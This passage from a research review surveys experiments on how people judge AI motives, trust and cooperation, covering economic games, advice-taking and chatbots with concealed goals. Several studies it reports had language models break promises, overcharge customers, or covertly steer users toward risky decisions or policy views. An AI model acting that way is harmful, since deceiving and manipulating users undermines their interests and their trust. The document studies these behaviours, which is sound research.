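The guessing game is a poor test of whether people expect selfishness, because a selfish opponent and a fair one might both choose zero. Other games give players a choice between helping a partner and taking more for themselves. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people recruited online played such games once with either a person or an AI agent. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and the agent copied choices that people had made in the same games.

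In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do.

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
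|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected roughly as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, and none of the differences in expectations was significant. But in the first three games, they cooperated significantly less with the AI than with a human.

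In those three games, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns more by defecting (taking the selfish option). In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner cuts the player's own earnings from 100 points to 50 and leaves the partner with nothing. People mostly cooperated with the AI in this game, so they were apparently trying to earn more for themselves rather than to beat the AI.

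In another game, participants could exploit a partner who had just taken a risk for their benefit. Only 22 percent reciprocated when the partner was an AI, compared with 43 percent when the partner was human. Those who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

The descriptions of the AI may partly explain why people expected as much cooperation from it as from a human. Participants had read that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans, which suggested that it would behave like one. Karpus and colleagues therefore ran more Trust and Chicken games with other descriptions. Some participants read nothing about how the AI reasoned, and others read that it earned money for an institution. They still did not expect less cooperation from it than from a human, and they still exploited it in the Trust game. The results in Chicken were less clear.

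People might expect a machine to be generous only because it has no obvious use for money, so generosity costs it nothing. The version with the institution helps test this explanation, because the institution stood to gain, as a company does from a shopping chatbot. People did not become more suspicious in that version.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that we return a person's cooperation partly because the person has given up something for us. If people think a machine only carries out its objective, they may see no sacrifice to repay. This would fit with people seeing little self-interest in machines, since an entity with no ends of its own has nothing to give up. People may also care less about harming something that cannot feel. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) used games with bots to test these links in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences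 trust*. As the title indicates, perceived experience affected how altruistically people treated a bot, and perceived agency affected how much they trusted it.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* concludes that willingness to exploit machines is not universal across cultures. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found relatively little of it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, nearly half of the participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, while only about 10 to 20 percent expected cooperation but defected. Around a quarter expected defection and defected too. This was slightly more common with a human partner than with an AI, so there was no sign that people expected more selfishness from the AI.

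### When ChatGPT decides for another person

The main evidence against this comes from a larger experiment with a language model. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decision, though that player still received the money. People trusted a human partner in 74 percent of cases and ChatGPT in 62 percent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with a human 56 percent of the time and with ChatGPT 49 percent.

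In Karpus and colleagues' Trust game, first players trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human. Dvorak's participants, however, seem to have expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from humans. An index of expected kindness, based on their choices, was 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.66 for humans. When asked directly, they rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4).

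The lower index comes from a version in which ChatGPT took over at random, so the other player had not chosen to use it. The index is therefore unlikely to reflect distrust of the kind of person who leaves a decision to ChatGPT.

A better explanation may be that people found ChatGPT hard to predict. In a coordination game, where players do well by making the same choice, 69 percent picked the most common option with a human partner, compared with 60 percent with ChatGPT. Expected selfishness cannot easily explain that difference, because a selfish partner would want to match their choice just as much as a kind one. Participants who found AI decisions harder to predict also made choices that reduced the players' earnings more. Unpredictability could also explain some of the lost trust, since trusting a partner is riskier when their choices are hard to predict.

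When participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they treated the unknown partner much like a human, even though they expected other players to use ChatGPT. If they had been convinced that ChatGPT was selfish, they should have become at least a little more careful.

When a model's winnings go to a person, it is also harder to tell whether a player is worried about the model's selfishness or the person's. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were, and paid participants for matching the most common answer. People judged a language model's divisions of money less appropriate than a human's, and thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a low offer may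 look like an attempt at exploitation. They think people are more likely to suspect a person of hiding behind the model than the model of acting for itself.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) tests the effect of the AI label separately from the effect of how an AI behaves. All 2,234 players were human, but the researchers told opponents that some were autonomous AI agents or AI delegates acting for a person. They expected the label to lower a player's earnings, but less so for delegates. However, lower earnings alone could not show that opponents expected selfishness. Karpus's participants expected the AI to cooperate and still left it with less, so researchers have to ask players what they expect as well as record what they do.

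### Promises, agency and repeated games

Players can form a different view of a machine once they have seen how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,152 people, some of whom played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with language models. The models were selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair models balanced both players' interests while slightly favouring their own. Before each round, the players exchanged messages and often agreed to cooperate. The selfish models frequently broke these agreements, the fair ones occasionally did and the cooperative ones never did.

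People cooperated with the fair models about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with both the selfish models and the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative ones always kept their promises. This resembles the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found, but here the machines were language models that could talk.

Afterwards, participants rated the cooperative models as more trustworthy and fair than humans, and higher on agency, described as the ability to act and take responsibility for one's actions. They considered the selfish models as intelligent as humans, although those models often said one thing and did another.

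Some of the students in the guessing game similarly expected the chatbots to reason well and share the prize. I think these results are good evidence that people can believe a language model is skilled at strategy without believing it has selfish goals. They are weaker evidence of how many people think this way, because most of the games did not measure both beliefs in the same person.

Communication can affect what players expect in repeated games. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with GPT-5.2. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

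Without communication, people cooperated with the model in 49 percent of rounds. This rose to 84 percent if they could chat with it once before a game. Chatting before every round made almost no further difference. When they chatted that often, people cooperated with the model at least as often as with another human.

The low figure without communication could mean that people expected the model to be selfish, or that they expected it to cooperate and hoped to exploit it. The model almost always cooperated in the first round, but people did so only 50 to 65 percent of the time. Anwar and Georgalos report choices and conversations rather than stated expectations, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

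Players who chatted before every round also used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. The researchers estimate that 40 percent cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15 percent with a human. With humans, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which protects a player from repeated exploitation. Unconditional cooperation lacks that protection, which suggests that many people did not expect the model to take advantage of them. However, the model rarely defected first, so it is hard to know what these players would have done if it had.

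They also had a selfish reason to cooperate. Over five rounds, two players who always cooperated would earn 150 points each. If one player always defected and the other retaliated from the second round on, the defector would earn 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. Exploitation was much more attractive in Karpus and colleagues' games, where people met their partner only once, so the partner could not retaliate.

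*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) finds that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, but that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation overall. Cooperation rates alone are a poor measure of how self-interested people think their partner is, because people may also cooperate less out of suspicion, uncertainty or a lack of guilt.

### Experts who can cheat

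Most of these games put players in roughly equal positions, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice often has less information than the chatbot, as the headphone customer did. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied a market in which experts can exploit customers who know less than they do, as a mechanic can exploit a driver who knows nothing about cars.

Each customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. Solving it was worth 10 points. An expert who knew which problem the customer had could provide an expensive treatment that solved either problem or a cheap one that solved only the small problem. In the version without protection for customers, the expert could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers who stayed away kept 1.6 points.

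If the price is 4, a customer who expects honest treatment expects to gain 6 points. One who expects always to get the cheap treatment has an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 4, an average gain of 1 point, which is less than they would get by staying away. Avoiding an expert at this price therefore suggests that the customer expects to be cheated.

When experts had no obligation to solve the problem, people approached language-model experts less often than human ones. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that people expect a language model to exploit them. But models that set more sensible prices attracted more customers, so some people may have stayed away because the price was too high even for an honest expert. Those who did suspect the models had good reason to, since the models earned more than human experts at the customers' expense.

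Erlei's customers knew every way an expert could cheat them, but outside the laboratory people may worry about costs that nobody has mentioned. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025), a human or a robot offered a small or a large discount. The more hidden costs people suspected, the less they trusted whoever made the offer. Once the analysis controlled for this suspicion, trust in the human and the robot did not differ significantly. A player who expects a chatbot to share £3 under fixed rules might still suspect a hidden cost if it offered an unusually cheap pair of headphones.

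## What happens when people are told, or must guess, a chatbot's motive

People who ask a chatbot for advice may have read a description of its purpose, or they may have to guess it from what the chatbot writes. In a game for money, by contrast, everyone knows from the rules what the players are trying to win.

### One chatbot with three descriptions

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, gave 310 people different descriptions of the same mental health support chatbot. The participants then talked with it for up to half an hour and considered whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, about a third read that it was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, and another third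 that its training had given it empathy. The rest read that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell them a service. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn compares the idea to the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill helps patients who believe in it.

The researchers had 160 people talk to a system that ran on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. The other 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules to produce its replies.

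Afterwards, participants chose the motive that best fitted their experience of the chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 percent of those told that it cared believed what they were told, compared with 79 percent of those told it had no motive and only 44 percent of those told it was manipulative.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the study's supplementary file. The file gives average ratings for the people who chose each motive but not the number of people, although the averages and test statistics fit only certain numbers:

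| Motive that people saw | GPT-3 (160 people) | ELIZA (150 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | about 78 | about 15 |
| None | about 63 | about 109 |
| Manipulative | about 16 | about 17 |

About 52 of the GPT-3 users had read that the chatbot was manipulative. At most 31 percent of them accepted this description, assuming everyone who saw manipulation came from that group. The equivalent maximum for ELIZA is 36 percent. It is unclear why MIT News gives a higher figure, but by both accounts most people rejected the description.

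With ELIZA, the caring description did no better. About 54 people had read it and at most 15 of them accepted it, so the 88 percent probably refers to GPT-3 users alone. Most of ELIZA's users saw no motive, and rated its replies as very repetitive and often senseless. A description seems to persuade people only if the chatbot's behaviour partly supports it.

### Why fewer people accepted the manipulative motive

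MIT News suggests people may try to see the good in AI, as they do in each other. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, thinks the negative description encouraged people to form their own opinion, because a warning may make people suspicious of everything, including the warning.

A simpler possibility is that participants who rejected the manipulative description were willing to believe in a bad motive but found no evidence of one. They had read that the chatbot would try to sell them something, which they could check, and it had no instructions to do so. People who expected empathy needed only some kind words, which GPT-3 could easily supply. A version in which the chatbot did eventually recommend a paid service would show how much the missing sales pitch mattered.

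### Trust, empathy and the tone of the conversation

The descriptions changed how people rated the GPT-3 chatbot, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Read: no motive | Read: manipulative | Read: caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| Gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| Would recommend it to a friend | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 |

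The caring description raised all four ratings. The manipulative one lowered trust by about 0.8 points but hardly affected the other three ratings, so people didn't think the chatbot much worse at its job. Unlike the caring description, Chen and colleagues' companion video lowered trust, compared with their tool video. People rated ELIZA close to the bottom of the scale for trust and empathy whichever description they had read.

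The gaps are much wider if we group GPT-3 users by the motive they came to believe the chatbot had. Those who thought it was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at 2.38, compared with 5.17 among those who thought it was caring. But the researchers could not assign these beliefs at random. People who thought the chatbot was manipulative also complained more that it didn't make sense (3.81 against 2.40), so a bad conversation could have caused both the distrust and the belief in a bad motive.

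The same problem affects the results on tone, which the researchers measured with two programs that scored how positive each message was. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, both the chatbot's messages and their own became less positive as the conversation went on, by about a tenth of a point at most on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive according to one program, while the other program's result fell just short of statistical significance. These users' own messages showed no clear change.

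Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which a suspicious user writes more coldly and the chatbot then does the same. That is plausible for a language model, which continues whatever text it receives. However, participants reported the motive only after the conversation, so they may have inferred it from how badly the conversation had gone. The evidence for the decline also comes from only about 16 people, and the analysis treated their several hundred messages as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

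### A true warning about a newer model

The 2023 percentages are a poor guide to how users would react now, because few people had talked to anything like GPT-3 when it was new, and today's chatbots are far more capable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a related experiment with GPT-5.6, although what people read about the chatbot's motive in that experiment was true.

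In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support a policy, using facts and evidence, without revealing that aim. All of them knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. A third were told nothing more, and another third saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. The rest saw the label, the chatbot's actual instructions, and a warning that its goal was to change their opinion.

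The AI label made practically no difference. At least 98 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI, whether or not they had seen the label. People who read the instructions agreed more strongly, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, and their opinions moved about half as far as the others'. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, so they put some of the blame on whoever was behind the chatbot.

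Even so, few of them can have been strongly convinced that it was manipulation. Based on the published figures, the average rating was about 3.2 out of 7 for people who had read the instructions and 2.6 for everyone else, both below the middle of the scale. People may accept that a chatbot has the goal of persuading them and still not call it manipulative, particularly when it uses facts to argue its case. A question about manipulation is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether people recognise a chatbot's goal.

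### A companion with its own topics

In both experiments, participants were told a motive before the conversation began. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), by contrast, 22 people chatted for about a month with Day, a companion chatbot, without knowing how it steered their conversations. Most were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through acquaintances.

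Before each chat, one language model read a participant's earlier conversations and wrote a profile of them, with goals for the next chat, such as understanding where a participant's guilt came from. A second model then wrote Day's messages using one of two strategies. In the "vertical" strategy, it kept asking about the same subject even if the participant tried to avoid it. In the "horizontal" strategy, it switched topics often and could say it was bored. Eighteen participants experienced both.

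Eleven of the 22 said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, largely because of how it asked questions. One felt "pushed" and wanted time to relax, and another said she was only responding while Day had more control. Sudden changes of subject gave a similar impression. One woman said Day had "a mind of its own" because, when she was complaining about something, it replied that it was more curious about something else.

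Participants also treated other behaviour as a sign of agency:

- Six mentioned Day's memory, which one found helpful and another unsettling.
- Some took its refusals as Day setting limits of its own, although the refusals may have come from the safety training of the underlying model.
- When a participant asked Day to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend", it carried on saying "boyfriend" because "partner" felt too formal. The researchers count this failure to adapt as something that could itself seem agentic.

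Persistence could also have the opposite effect. Eight participants found Day fake when it kept returning to the same topic, as if it were following a script. A chatbot that asks about law school three times may seem determined to find something out, or it may seem like a program stuck in a loop.

Noticing that Day was steering the chats was also easier than working out its goals. The researchers showed participants their profiles and Day's goals only after the month of chats. One man then said he'd had "no clue" Day had conversational goals. Yun and colleagues don't report how many participants had guessed any of the goals correctly.

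All 22 saw their conversations differently after this. Eleven became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One of them had thought Day noticed that they didn't want to go deeper, but the horizontal strategy never went deeper with anyone. Another participant saw Day as more purposeful after learning about the mechanism, and called it "the mastermind of our conversation". A third participant did not care about the mechanism, and compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works.

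Sixteen participants still credited Day with adapting to them, and people kept saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Yun and colleagues call this "pragmatic anthropomorphism", meaning that people interact socially with a chatbot while remaining aware that it is artificial. That seems a fair description, but we can't tell from the interviews how literally each person meant such remarks.

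The experiment had no version of Day without goals. An ordinary chatbot that asked as many questions might have made just as many people feel it had an agenda, so we can't conclude that the eleven out of 22 who felt this about Day had detected its goals.

### A chatbot that worked against its users

Day's goals were mostly to get to know people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful aim. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might get a chatbot instructed to steer them toward high-risk decisions without revealing that it had an agenda.

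About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM marked replies that used a manipulative tactic, and users could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other participants saw only the conversation.

Afterwards, Smith and colleagues asked everyone to describe in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve. This is exactly the question needed to find out how often people identify a hidden goal, but the published results contain no count of correct answers for either group. The other ratings, from 1 to 7, give an indirect picture:

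| Rating before the researchers revealed the aim | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| I trust that it had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Its advice pushed me toward one conclusion | 4.30 | 5.55 |

Without help, people on average agreed that a chatbot instructed to mislead them had good intentions. They also leaned slightly toward agreeing that its advice was one-sided, so at least some must have noticed that it was pushing them toward one conclusion without concluding that this was meant to harm them. One-sided advice can be well meant, as when a friend is sure that you should change jobs.

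When the researchers then revealed the hidden aim, the unaided group's rating for one-sidedness rose from 4.30 to 5.28. People in this group more often said the aim was news to them, while people who had used DISARM more often said it confirmed a suspicion. This is the study's best evidence that many unaided users had missed the aim, though it doesn't show what percentage did.

DISARM's interface took its information from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so users were in effect given the chatbot's motive. Their lower trust therefore doesn't show that they had become better at detecting motives. They were much like the people in the 2023 experiment who had read that their chatbot was manipulative, except that this time the description was true and they could compare it with particular sentences.

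People who had DISARM also rarely challenged the chatbot about its motive. Smith and colleagues analysed 1,927 of their messages and found that users confronted the chatbot about manipulation or an agenda in only 4.6 percent. Users disputed the content of the advice in 28.4 percent, for instance by giving a counter-example, and about 40 percent of messages contained no resistance. Because every user had seen an explicit warning, the small number of accusations may understate how many people suspected a motive.

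How obvious the manipulation is also matters. In an early trial with 12 people, participants often recognised the chatbot's intent on their own, and the researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment. One participant could tell the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Even the researchers found it difficult to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

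### Suspecting a motive and detecting one

People can believe that chatbots could have hidden motives before reading any of their answers. Before their conversations, 67 percent of participants in the DISARM experiment agreed that AI assistants are generally honest about what they are trying to do, and 13 percent disagreed. 55 percent agreed that assistants generally have their users' best interests in mind, and 17 percent disagreed.

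Learning one chatbot's motive did not necessarily change that general opinion. After unaided participants learned that their chatbot had tried to manipulate them, they rated AI assistants in general as less honest about their aims (4.52, down from 5.03). But they agreed almost as much as before that assistants have users' best interests in mind (4.54, down from 4.60). They may have blamed the people who wrote the instructions, or seen this chatbot as an exception.

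Detecting a hidden goal means telling chatbots that have one apart from those that don't. Suppose a customer uses 100 shopping chatbots, half of which have secret instructions to favour one brand. A customer who suspects all of them is right about the 50 biased ones and wrong about the other 50. This customer can't detect a hidden goal, because they firmly believe that every chatbot has one. A more trusting customer who suspects 30 of the biased chatbots and 5 of the honest ones misses more hidden goals, but is much better at telling the two kinds apart.

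Measuring detection therefore requires knowing both how often people see a hidden goal when there is one and how often they see one when there isn't. The GPT-3 users who saw manipulation in 2023 saw a motive that nobody had given the chatbot, so their responses can only count toward the second rate. Everybody who used Day or the harmful adviser faced a chatbot with a real goal, so those experiments could only have supplied the first.

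*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), the study on which the harmful adviser was based, used a design that could supply both. Its 1,035 participants asked for everyday advice from a chatbot that had a harmful hidden incentive, a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user, or no hidden incentive. Researchers could add the question about what the assistant was trying to achieve and compare how often people named a hidden goal in each case. The chatbots with a well-meaning hidden incentive would be especially useful, because they could show whether people notice being steered even when they like the result.

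## Perceived mind and the taking of advice

People who see a mind in a chatbot might trust it more, as they would a knowledgeable friend, or they might trust it less, because something with a mind could have motives. Psychologists have tested this by asking people what they think ChatGPT is capable of and recording how often they take its advice.

### An early survey about consciousness

The questions come from a survey that the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming published in April 2024. According to the University of Waterloo, they asked a stratified sample of 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, whether it had other capacities such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions, and how often they used it. The ratings of these capacities formed two dimensions, which the researchers called experience and intelligence.

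Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67 percent of respondents attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT and 33 percent attributed none, on a scale from 1 (clearly none) to 100. More frequent users of such tools gave higher ratings. The headline overstates the result, because the 67 percent includes everyone who chose a number above 1. Someone who answered 3 probably meant only that they couldn't rule consciousness out.

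The survey is now mainly of historical interest, partly because a later study got different results. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans the same question in July and August 2024. This time 43 percent chose the lowest rating, and half answered 6 or less. The mean was 21.5, compared with 25.6 in July 2023. The researchers suspect that the two samples simply differed, though the AIMS ratings of AI's feelings have also fallen since 2023.

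Frequent chatbot use was no longer associated with higher ratings once the analysis included other kinds of AI. Frequent use of companion apps such as Replika was associated with higher ratings, although most participants had never tried one. What people use a chatbot for may therefore matter more than how often they use it.

### Forty questions about populations

The 2024 study was mainly an experiment on trust. Participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other capacities, and also took a quiz on the populations of countries, with questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. About half did the quiz first. After answering, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own.

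Colombatto and colleagues measured trust as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to ChatGPT's answer. If ChatGPT disagreed with a participant on 15 of the 40 questions and she switched on 9 of them, her advice-taking rate would be 60 percent. On average, the advice conflicted with participants' answers on 39 percent of questions, and they switched on 58 percent of those.

The researchers took the advice attributed to ChatGPT from people who had done the quiz earlier, so that they could control its quality. It was right 62.5 percent of the time, almost as often as the participants were before they saw it (62.7 percent). Each question had two possible answers, so one side was right in every disagreement, and because the two sides were about equally accurate, the advice was right in about half of them. Switching to the advice therefore barely changed participants' accuracy.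 A high advice-taking rate in this quiz is a sign of trust in ChatGPT, not of skill at recognising good advice.

### Consciousness, experience and intelligence

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people who thought ChatGPT might be conscious took more of its advice. These people took slightly less, with a correlation of −0.10. The team had planned to test 200 people but kept recruiting when the result was unclear. This makes ordinary significance tests less reliable, so they also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor for a correlation in either direction was 0.47, too close to 1 to show whether a correlation exists. For a positive correlation it was 0.02, meaning that the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. This is strong evidence against the idea that people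 who see ChatGPT as conscious will follow its advice more readily, at least on geography questions.

Consciousness ratings may hide two opposite tendencies in how people take advice, because they correlated with ratings of both experience and intelligence. The experience ratings covered ten capacities, including fear, pleasure and guilt, and averaged 12 on the scale from 1 to 100. The intelligence ratings covered another ten, including memory, reasoning and planning, and averaged 59. In a regression that included both dimensions, people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher took more of its advice (a coefficient of 0.31), and people who rated its experience higher took less (−1.04). The Bayesian analysis strongly favoured including both.

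The coefficient of 0.31 means that someone who rated intelligence 10 points higher would change their answer in about 3 percent more of the disagreements. Colombatto and colleagues call the relationship strong, but its practical effect is weaker than the evidence for it. A difference of 25 points, about one standard deviation, corresponds to roughly one extra change of answer in 15 disagreements.

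The figure for experience, −1.04, isn't directly comparable, though it looks far larger. The regression also included an interaction, a term that lets the effect of one rating depend on the other. Unless the researchers centred the ratings first, which the large standard error makes unlikely, −1.04 applies to a person who gives ChatGPT zero for intelligence, and hardly anyone did. With the published interaction of 0.01, the coefficient for someone who gave ChatGPT the average intelligence rating, 59, would be about −1.04 + 0.01 × 59, or −0.45. Rounding in the published interaction alone could put it anywhere between about −0.75 and −0.15.

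Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. People might react differently when they want advice about a divorce. In the conversations that Kadambi and colleagues studied, a chatbot's warmth and its grasp of what the user was thinking predicted trust, and the chatbot's style had larger effects when the topic was personal, such as relationship advice. In the 2023 experiment, describing a mental health chatbot as caring also raised trust.

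People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of it. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that seeing ChatGPT as conscious makes people rely on it.

### Why intelligence is not quite agency

Three of the ten intelligence items (memory, planning and communication) are also among the seven agency capacities in the 2007 survey, and a fourth, reasoning, is close to the survey's "thought" capacity. The other six are attention, knowing, choosing, considering, deciding and intelligence itself. The intelligence items don't include self-control or morality, the two capacities that loaded most strongly on agency.

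How ChatGPT compares with other things can depend on whether a study measures agency or thinking. ChatGPT scored below a chicken on agency in the 26-entity study, which defined agency as planning and self-control. Stone found two factors much like Colombatto's, called Thinking and Experience, and participants rated ChatGPT above animals and infants on Thinking. People can evidently consider a chatbot a better thinker than an animal but less of an agent.

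Neither set of items measures whose goals the planning serves. Two customers of the headphone shop could both rate its assistant 90 for planning, one because it found the right pair quickly and the other because it neatly steered the conversation toward the company's own model. Their ratings would produce the same intelligence score, although only the second customer suspects the assistant of working for someone else.

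Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that a system's intelligence is independent of whether it generates goals. On this account, language models are highly intelligent but generate no goals, while the worm *C. elegans* has minimal intelligence but generates its own. Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. In the Malaysian survey of moral advisers, respondents who found chatbots more intelligent were no more likely to think that chatbots act on their own intentions.

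The advice-taking experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that people who think ChatGPT can reason, remember and plan are more willing to accept its answers to factual questions. It doesn't show how people treat a chatbot that they believe has plans of its own.

### Which comes first

People may take ChatGPT's advice because they think it is intelligent, or they may decide it is intelligent after agreeing with it. Colombatto and colleagues could partly check this because they varied the order of the tasks. Intelligence ratings did not differ significantly between people who had already received the advice (60.3 on average) and those who had not (58.5). People whose advice happened to be more accurate did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent either, so the quiz apparently did little to shape their opinion.

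That still doesn't show that the opinion caused the trust. Years of good answers from ChatGPT, or an enthusiasm for technology, could lead someone both to rate it highly and to follow its advice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the machine video reduced reliance on contradictory answers without changing ratings of mental capacities.

The participants had little chance to learn how good the advice was, because the quiz never showed them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Some had a model that had always been right in earlier conversations, and others had one that had always been wrong.

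| | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answer not shown | 38% | 48% |

Only people who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the model that gave false advice. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only when they had evidence of mistakes. People's initial opinion of a chatbot can therefore determine how much of its advice they take until something contradicts that opinion.

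An experiment that changed only how intelligent a chatbot seemed would give better evidence about cause. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried something like this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, with 270 American Reddit users. An AI assistant appeared beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some people it only summarised the post, while for others it also labelled the topic and checked facts. Those who saw all three functions considered the assistant more versatile, but didn't reliably rate it as more intelligent or trustworthy. Adding an explanation of its output didn't reliably raise these ratings either.

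### Whether a capable planner makes people wary

ChatGPT had nothing to gain from a wrong answer in the population quiz, so participants had no reason to fear its intelligence. A better test would be to tell half of the participants that the adviser wins money whenever they get a question wrong. If people worry about clever opponents, those in this half who rate the adviser's planning highly should be the most reluctant to take its advice.

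No experiment seems to have done exactly this, but several have measured both impressions of a system's abilities and trust in its motives. Mao and colleagues divided trust into ability, integrity and benevolence, which they measured with statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind". Participants trusted the assistant's ability most, with an average rating of 5.40 out of 7, followed by its integrity (4.81) and its benevolence (4.14).

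People who found the assistant more intelligent also rated it more benevolent, the opposite of what would be expected if perceived intelligence made them wary. The standardised coefficient for perceived intelligence was 0.651 for ability, 0.493 for integrity and 0.364 for benevolence. People who found the assistant more like a person, with a personality of its own, also thought it more benevolent (0.335), but not more able or honest.

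These relationships could reflect a halo effect, in which a generally good impression raises every rating. The assistant was also summarising a post for its readers and had no obvious reason to deceive them. Wang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test because each player could gain by betraying the other. People who rated a language model as more intelligent still cooperated with it more. Of the traits they rated, intelligence was the strongest predictor of cooperation with the models, much stronger than fairness, and trustworthiness was not a significant predictor.

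People also tended to rate a model as slightly more intelligent if it had broken more of its promises (a correlation of 0.11). Some may have admired successful deception. But participants gave all these ratings after ten rounds, so a rewarding game could have made a partner seem clever in hindsight. Most participants were Chinese university students, who may judge machines differently from other people.

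People also connect ability with good will when they learn of a bad motive. Users whom DISARM warned about manipulation rated the chatbot lower than other users did for both capability and good intentions. Smith and colleagues conclude that the warned users did not necessarily see it as less competent, only as less trustworthy in how it used its competence. But someone who thought they had caught a skilled manipulator would have had no reason to lower its capability score. Many users may have taken "capable" to mean capable of giving good advice, or may have marked down everything about a chatbot they had come to dislike.

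This makes it hard to use correlations between average ratings to find people who consider a chatbot both clever and untrustworthy. There may be many such people, even if those who like or dislike everything about the chatbot outnumber them.

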